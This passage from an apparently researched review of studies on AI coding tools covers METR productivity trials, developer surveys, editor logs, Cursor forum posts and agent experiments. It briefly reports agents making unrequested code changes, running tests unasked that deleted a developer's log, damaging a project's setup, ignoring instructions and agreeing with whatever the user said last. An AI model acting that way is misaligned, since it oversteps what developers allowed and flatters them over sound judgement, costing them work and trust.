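METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the estimate for the returning developers differs greatly from the slowdown of early 2025.

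METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who and what dropped out:

- More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants admitted that they held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20.
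- Some participants didn't finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them.
- People who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited.

METR concludes that the true gain is probably larger than the estimate, because the missing tasks are the ones on which developers expected AI to help most. That argument relies on developers' expectations, which were wrong by more than 40 percentage points in the first trial. Still, a developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two can be badly wrong and still save a lot of time. METR is probably right about the direction, but nobody can tell from these data how large the gain is.

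METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold gain on a single task supports the view that gains have grown since early 2025, but the pilot did not compare either model with working unaided.

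Developers' beliefs about their gains have risen too. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, even though METR had designed two of the questions to produce roughly the same answer.

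METR has reasons to think some of these numbers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. They could inspect public work from two, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

As of May 2026, the only study METR knew of that had compared people's perceived gains with their measured gains on the same metric was its own 2025 trial. So nobody knows whether developers using current tools still overestimate their gains, or by how much.

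### Two years of editor logs

*Evolving with AI* analyzes logs from four JetBrains editors between October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and October 2024. The sample includes 400 devices whose users used JetBrains AI Assistant, which offers both chat and completion, every month from April 2024, and 400 devices that had never used it. For each device, the study counts five kinds of action per month and estimates how fast the counts were rising or falling. It also includes a separate survey of 62 developers about how AI had changed their work.

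| | Monthly change, AI users | Monthly change, non-users | What survey respondents said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82.3% felt more productive; 56.5% spent less time coding |
| Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 | 48.4% thought their code had improved, 9.7% that it had got worse |
| Deletions, including undos | +102 | +7.6 | 43.5% edited their code more, 50% saw no change |
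| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37.1% used more outside code, 19.4% less |
| Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 25.8% switched context more, 21% less, 53.2% saw no change |

Developers' reports differ most clearly from the logs on typing and deleting. Most respondents said they spent less time coding, while AI users in the logs typed more every month. AI users also deleted more, making about one extra deletion for every six extra characters they typed, compared with about one for every ten among non-users. Half of the survey respondents had noticed no change in how much they edited. One developer who had given up on AI also mentioned time wasted looking for the right prompt, which these counts don't include.

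The researchers attribute the mismatch to the limits of memory, since survey respondents sum up months of work in one answer while a log records each event. They expect the gap to persist with agents because it comes from people rather than a particular tool.

That may be right, but this is a much weaker test of judgement than METR's. The survey respondents weren't the people in the logs, and only 23 of the 62 used JetBrains AI Assistant. More used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. The survey questions also don't match the logged counts exactly. "Code from external sources" in the survey included libraries, which nobody needs to paste. Some of the changes are also too small for anyone to notice. If the number of pastes per month rises by one each month, after two years a developer makes about two dozen more pastes a month, or roughly one more per working day.

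How the researchers chose devices probably also exaggerates the trends. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, but non-users only had to be active at the beginning and the end, and months without activity counted as zero. Any gaps in the AI users' records therefore fall mostly in the earlier months, which makes their activity appear to rise. The researchers acknowledge that AI users were more active in general and don't claim that AI caused the differences.

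Schrijver's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Beyond Acceptance Rates*, supports the result on typing with a different comparison. Schrijver analysed over 40 million actions by 26,000 users of 13 JetBrains editors. Users with AI help had longer sessions and made 10% to 30% more typing actions per hour. Longer sessions alone can't explain the higher hourly rate, but people who type a lot may also be more likely to adopt AI.

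Schrijver also counted how often people ran their code. In PyCharm Professional, an editor for Python, people without AI ran it about 11 times an hour, and users of AI Assistant 7 to 7.5 times. In RustRover, an editor for Rust, the two groups barely differed. Fewer runs might mean that people trusted generated code without testing it, or that they accepted short suggestions they could check by eye. Schrijver did not survey the users, so the thesis provides evidence on their behaviour but not on how well they perceive it.

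### How a slower task can feel faster

Developers seem to misjudge their gains by more than the common explanation, that they don't count time spent waiting for the AI, can account for. In a rough calculation from METR's figures, an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes on average with AI allowed, and developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. In the labelled recordings, waiting for output took up 4% of the time and reviewing and cleaning up AI code another 9%, or about 15 minutes together. Developers who forgot all of that time would still remember spending a little over 100 minutes, so they would see no saving.

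Much of the error must come from something else. The recordings showed time spent on prompting and somewhat more idle time, which developers may also have forgotten. Or they may have remembered the 119 minutes correctly but assumed the issue would have taken 149 without AI, which would mean AI let them finish in 20% less time. That mistake is easy to make when code appears in seconds and developers imagine typing it all by hand.

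Effort may also distort the estimate. One developer in the trial said working with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. If people judge how long a job took partly by how hard it was, two easy hours will seem shorter than two hard ones. The SAP developers' results would fit this, since their workload ratings fell more clearly than their times, but neither team tested the idea directly.

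Developers also get very little feedback on whether AI makes them faster. Each person in METR's trial finished about 15 issues, roughly half of them with AI, and the issues took anywhere from minutes to hours. It would be hard to notice a 19% slowdown by feel from so few tasks of such different lengths. Even with all 246 issues, the researchers could only narrow it to between 2% and 39%. Without clear evidence, people probably stick with what they already believed, which would explain why the speedup developers estimated after the study (20%) was so close to the one they had forecast (24%).

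Timed trials also miss gains that arise because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day and spends an hour on each document and each pull request (a proposed set of code changes). Before AI, the engineer produces four of each. If AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests in the same eight hours.

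The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The increase in the day's value lies somewhere in between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The gap between the three figures widens as AI gets better at one kind of task. In a second example, the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, and the gains are 67%, 200% and 124%.

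Trials that fix the tasks in advance measure roughly how much time AI saves on work developers would have done anyway. A developer thinking back over a week with AI is more likely to estimate how long everything they did with it would have taken without it, and that estimate could be accurate. For example, someone who had AI build a dashboard for their data can honestly say that it saved days, even if they would never have spent those days on a dashboard.

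This helps explain the threefold speed-up in METR's survey, but it explains little of the 2025 gap, because Becker and colleagues asked specifically about the issues in the trial. The nearest equivalent in the trial is extra work on the same issue. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). But those who said AI had led them to do more on each issue were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if the extra work had caused the slowdown.

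### What ratings can still show

After the 2025 trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although it had probably slowed them down. Becker and colleagues doubt that they continued only because they misjudged their speed. Someone who would rather correct a draft than write one may reasonably accept taking somewhat longer, and timing the tasks doesn't measure that preference.

Developers know whether they enjoyed using a tool and want to keep using it, so ratings are a natural way to find out. Their ratings of effort are somewhat less reliable, as White and colleagues' experiment with Gemini suggested. Ratings are weakest when they depend on a comparison nobody observed, as with the SAP developers' strong agreement that Copilot saved them time.

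Changes in ratings may be more reliable than the ratings themselves. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each year, comparing years mostly cancels out the exaggeration. METR's respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and the estimates from METR's trials moved in the same direction. But respondents gave both answers at the same time, so the 2025 figure depends on their memory of a year earlier.

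The developers who turned down METR's second trial gave up $50 an hour for work on projects of their own choosing, partly because they didn't want to work without AI on half of their tasks. That is stronger evidence of how much they wanted AI than a rating would be, though they may have wanted it because they overestimated the time it saved.

In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence because a language model estimated the salaries, some respondents named sums larger than their whole pay, and employees don't receive most of the value of their own productivity. For future surveys, METR suggests asking managers how much more their staff produce, and making the salary question real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

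## Cursor and the move from chat to agents in the editor

Most of the developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor, although it had probably slowed them down. Cursor's public forum, where people report bugs, request features and swap advice, gives a broader picture of what users think of the editor. For *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026) collected 14,714 posts written there between August 2023 and November 2025. By early 2025 Cursor's chat panel could also work as an agent, so the posts cover part of the move from chat to agents.

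### What Cursor's users praise and complain about

The three researchers read 1,000 posts, drew up a list of topics from them, and had GPT-5 mini label the rest. The model also labeled each post as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers checked 1,000 of these sentiment labels by hand and agreed with 81%.

Overall, 44.7% of posts were negative and 17.8% positive. These are the six most common subjects, plus two smaller ones that drew almost nothing but complaints:

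| Subject | Share of all posts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: what Cursor indexes, standing rules, chat history | 13.2% | 21% | 34% |
| Models and how Cursor picks between them | 11.3% | 23% | 39% |
| Layout and interaction | 9.5% | 17% | 47% |
| Agents: tasks, edits across files | 7.8% | 25% | 46% |
| Billing and usage limits | 7.7% | 7% | 48% |
| Editing: completion, code navigation, support for languages | 6.5% | 13% | 55% |
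| Agent reliability | 2.7% | 7% | 81% |
| Slow or stuck answers | 1.4% | 0% | 94% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the features users praise most also frustrate them most. Context had the most positive posts (406) and the most negative ones (667), partly because people write about it so much. The shares within each subject are more informative. Among the large subjects, agents had the highest share of praise, and also a higher share of complaints than context or models. Users complained about agents that got stuck in loops, broke working code or ignored instructions.

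According to the paper's summary, 71% of posts concern core mechanisms such as context, models and agents. Without posts about installing Cursor, logging in and the look of the interface, the figure is 43%.

A forum is a poor place to measure satisfaction, because people mostly go there when something has failed. The count of positive posts is also doubtful. The feature request section accounts for 61% of them, and Xue and colleagues interpret this as people asking for more of what already works. But they defined a positive post as one whose main purpose is to express satisfaction, and the main purpose of a feature request is to ask for something, so the model may have misclassified polite requests as praise. Without that section, 9% of posts are positive and 53% are negative.

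Of the posts by people who described Cursor as their main editor, 33% were positive, compared with 13% of posts by people who used it alongside another editor. This could mean that Cursor gets better with regular use, or only that people who dislike it don't make it their main editor.

The most-viewed complaints in 2023 and much of 2024 concerned setup and access. They then shifted to what Cursor could do, to pricing in the third quarter of 2025, and to reliability at the end of that year. Users said they couldn't see how much of their quota they had used. Agents probably make this worse, since one request can trigger many model calls and the developer can't easily guess how many.

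### What changes when chat can edit files and run commands

In ordinary chat, the model replies with text and the developer does everything after that. An agent's model can also reply with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as search the project, change a file or run a command. The editor carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

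Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, show this with a bug in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning:

1. The developer copies the bug report into Cursor's chat panel.
2. The agent searches the project for the relevant code.
3. It describes the fault, based on what the search returned, and edits the code to fix it.
4. The developer asks for a unit test. The agent writes one and runs it.
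5. The developer goes through the proposed changes, rejects one where the agent has wrongly altered a function call, and reviews the other five.

With a chat assistant that could only answer questions, the developer would have had to find the right file, paste the code in, copy the fix out, run the test and paste back any error. The agent does all of this. The developer still has to judge the result, which is now a set of separate changes, some possibly in files the developer has never opened.

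Reading a command's output helps the agent only when the output reveals the mistake. In the invented example, Mara spent 15 minutes tracing why some dates were a day off. An agent could have run the function on her file and fixed any crash without her. But dates that are a day off don't cause a crash, so the agent would have caught the mistake only if it had the correct dates to compare against.

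Letting an agent run commands also adds risk, because the editor can undo a proposed edit but can't always undo a command. One developer in Kumar and colleagues' study was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests without being asked, which deleted the log. Another had to abandon a task because a long series of commands had damaged the project's setup.

Even asking a question is less straightforward with an agent. The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for a code change. Sometimes this was welcome, and one developer said the agent had anticipated what they wanted. But these unrequested changes explain why some of the developers Tang and colleagues studied told the assistant only to analyse.

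### Copilot against an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in an experiment in April and May 2025. The 20 participants were students, though three quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. All used Copilot every week, and none had used a coding agent. They worked for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order.

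The tasks were harder than in most of the earlier experiments. Some participants gathered data from the web and wrote a program to analyse it, while others added a feature to a large existing library or fixed a bug in one. The researchers picked problems that agents had failed to solve alone. Each participant got the same type of task with both tools. OpenHands ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. When using Copilot, participants could choose that model or one of several comparable models.

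Participants solved 60% of tasks with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02), so the success rate was more than twice as high with OpenHands. The 35% increase reported in the paper is the difference in percentage points. No participant solved either data analysis problem with Copilot.

Copilot includes completion, but participants mostly pasted the task description into its chat, so the study comes close to comparing chat with an agent. The comparison is imperfect because the models could differ and OpenHands ran in a browser. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

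Some of the gain came from setup rather than writing code. Participants using Copilot had to install the right version of Python and the libraries the project needed, which took one of them about 8 of the 40 minutes. OpenHands did this by itself. Developers working on their own project have usually done this already, so they would probably gain less.

Whether OpenHands took less effort than Copilot depends on whether the agent's working time counts. Participants who solved the task spent an average of 12.5 minutes on it with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot (p = 0.01). The researchers counted the whole time for Copilot, but for OpenHands they counted only the time between the agent finishing and the participant's next message. With the agent's working time included, OpenHands took 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than Copilot.

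Whether the effort really halved therefore depends on what people do while the agent works. They could do something else, but the developers in Kumar and colleagues' study watched the agent work after 84% of their prompts, and one OpenHands user reported "just kind of sitting there". The averages also cover different people and tasks, since far fewer participants succeeded with Copilot.

Participants agreed that OpenHands let them do things they could not have done before and was less mentally demanding. They had no significant preference on speed, focus or satisfaction. They leaned against continuing to use OpenHands in place of Copilot (p = 0.04), even though they had solved more than twice as many tasks with it. In METR's first trial, by contrast, developers were slower with AI, but most kept using Cursor afterwards.

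A likely reason is that they found the agent hard to follow. About 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, though the overall difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). One participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another had not expected ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. Another participant found Copilot's mistakes instructive, saying "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes". Shen and Tamkin gave the same explanation for their participants' learning.

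### Working in steps or delegating at once

Kumar and colleagues watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use Cursor's agent, then running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in public projects they had contributed to. The developers dropped four issues for unrelated reasons and were satisfied with the fix in 16 of the other 29 (55%).

Some developers gave the agent the whole issue at once. Others split it into parts, asked for one, checked it and moved on to the next. The researchers compared success under these two strategies, and under several other habits:

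| What the developer did | Success if they did | Success if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in steps instead of handing over the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 11 of 14 issues | 5 of 15 |
| Told the agent things they knew about the project | 14 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 | 6 of 10 |

The researchers ran no significance tests because the numbers are so small. Developers who worked in steps also read more of the existing code and shared their own knowledge more often, so the advantage may not come from the steps themselves.

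Developers chose their own strategy, which usually makes such a comparison unreliable, but here it may have understated the difference. One developer who had used Cursor before said they delegated small, contained issues entirely and guided the agent through issues that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, those who delegated at once had easier work and still succeeded less often. However, developers judged their own success at the end of an hour, and six of the 16 fixes still needed more testing or configuration.

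Working in steps takes more attention, with 11.0 prompts per issue compared with 7.0, but that seems to have been worthwhile with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models finish much larger jobs in one go, so the 38% figure is out of date and developers can safely hand over larger jobs. Working in steps may still help, because a developer who checks each part can catch a mistake before more code builds on it and add facts about the project when they matter.

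Other experienced developers describe working in much the same way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that they plan before the agent starts and check what it produces, unlike in "vibe coding", where a person describes what they want and accepts the result without much inspection. The developers considered agents suitable for straightforward tasks that they could describe well, but not for complex ones, and they enjoyed using agents as long as they stayed in control.

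### What developers reported in 2026

Stack Overflow's annual developer survey received 30,903 responses in 2026. Among respondents who use AI, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). The share using agents was 31% in 2025 and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026 (Stack Overflow, *Getting ready for 2026 results*, 2026). The surveys asked different groups and worded the question differently, but the growth is too large for those differences to explain.

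As Our World in Data explains in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents select themselves, and Stack Overflow advertises the survey mostly to its own readers. The survey may therefore understate the use of AI, because developers who now take all their questions to an assistant have less reason to visit the site. Among respondents, 64% said they go to Stack Overflow less for simple questions.

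Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports a jump in trust, with 87% having some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The two figures aren't comparable. The earlier survey asked for a degree of trust, such as "somewhat" or "highly", while the new one offered conditions:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
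| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Someone who trusts AI only when they can check it might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. The table is better read as showing that fewer than one in 14 respondents trust AI with important decisions, and nearly half trust it if checking is easy.

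Attitudes have changed much less than use. In 2026, 62% of respondents viewed AI tools favourably and 21.5% unfavourably, compared with 59.7% and 20.4% in 2025. In 2024, the favourable share was 72%. Only 22% said they were happy at work and 33% said they were not, but the survey doesn't show whether AI is a factor.

JetBrains published its annual survey of 28,945 developers in November 2026. The figures here need some caution because they come from DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item that a language model wrote. Among employed developers, 96% used at least one AI tool at work. More than half of those who used agents had relied on AI for over 60% of their development tasks in the past month. While 55% thought AI made them more creative, 46% felt less ownership of their code, and 58% had to do extra review of what AI had written.

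Other surveys also suggest that work now piles up at review. In October, JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) named review as the bottleneck in place of writing code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers by the publisher LeadDev. In that survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half said that each developer now opened at least 25% more pull requests than before AI. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from such answers, but JetBrains and *Code with Me or for Me?* provide similar evidence.

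Review may also be one reason why developers now report smaller savings. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The models improved a great deal over that year, so the tools can hardly have become that much less useful. Developers may have started counting the time they spend correcting AI output, or they may have got used to the new pace and stopped comparing it with work without AI. METR's surveys conflict with this result, since they found estimates rising over a similar period. Both sets of figures are self-reported, without measured times.

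### Which uses of chat agents have absorbed

Agents have taken over the uses of chat that change the project, such as writing code and setting up the environment. They have also largely taken over debugging when the fault shows up in the output. In Stack Overflow's survey, 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where an unwanted command could do the most damage.

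Bugs remain harder than one might expect from that 61%. Using Cursor's agent in early 2025, the developers Kumar and colleagues studied fixed all five bugs that affected only the look of an interface, which they could check by looking at the screen, but 5 of the 13 others. Several wanted more help finding where a fault was, which involves asking about the code before asking for a change.

Developers still ask questions as well as request changes, often in the same panel. Half of the prompts in Kumar and colleagues' study asked for code changes, 27% asked for explanations of existing code and 11% for explanations of what the agent had just done. Among Stack Overflow's respondents, 70% ask an AI their questions, but 72% also rely on coworkers for specific answers. One participant in *Code with Me or for Me?* preferred Copilot's "ask" mode because reading its answers helped them understand the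 code.

Developers still do part of the planning, such as splitting an issue into parts and deciding which facts about the project the agent needs. Chat can help with this if the developer leaves the question open. Most of Kumar and colleagues' participants gave instructions, and several found that the agent simply agreed with whatever they had said last. One instead asked the agent whether a change might have negative consequences, solved the issue, and learned about unnecessary type checks elsewhere in the code. This is a single case, but developers lose this kind of help when they delegate the whole job at the start.

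Review is the least settled part of working with agents. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers did not think of the agent as a reviewer. They looked at the changed code after 67% of the responses that altered it and read the agent's explanation after 31%, and several complained that the explanations were too long. In the LeadDev survey, however, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. An agent reviewing its own code can catch slips, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the code.
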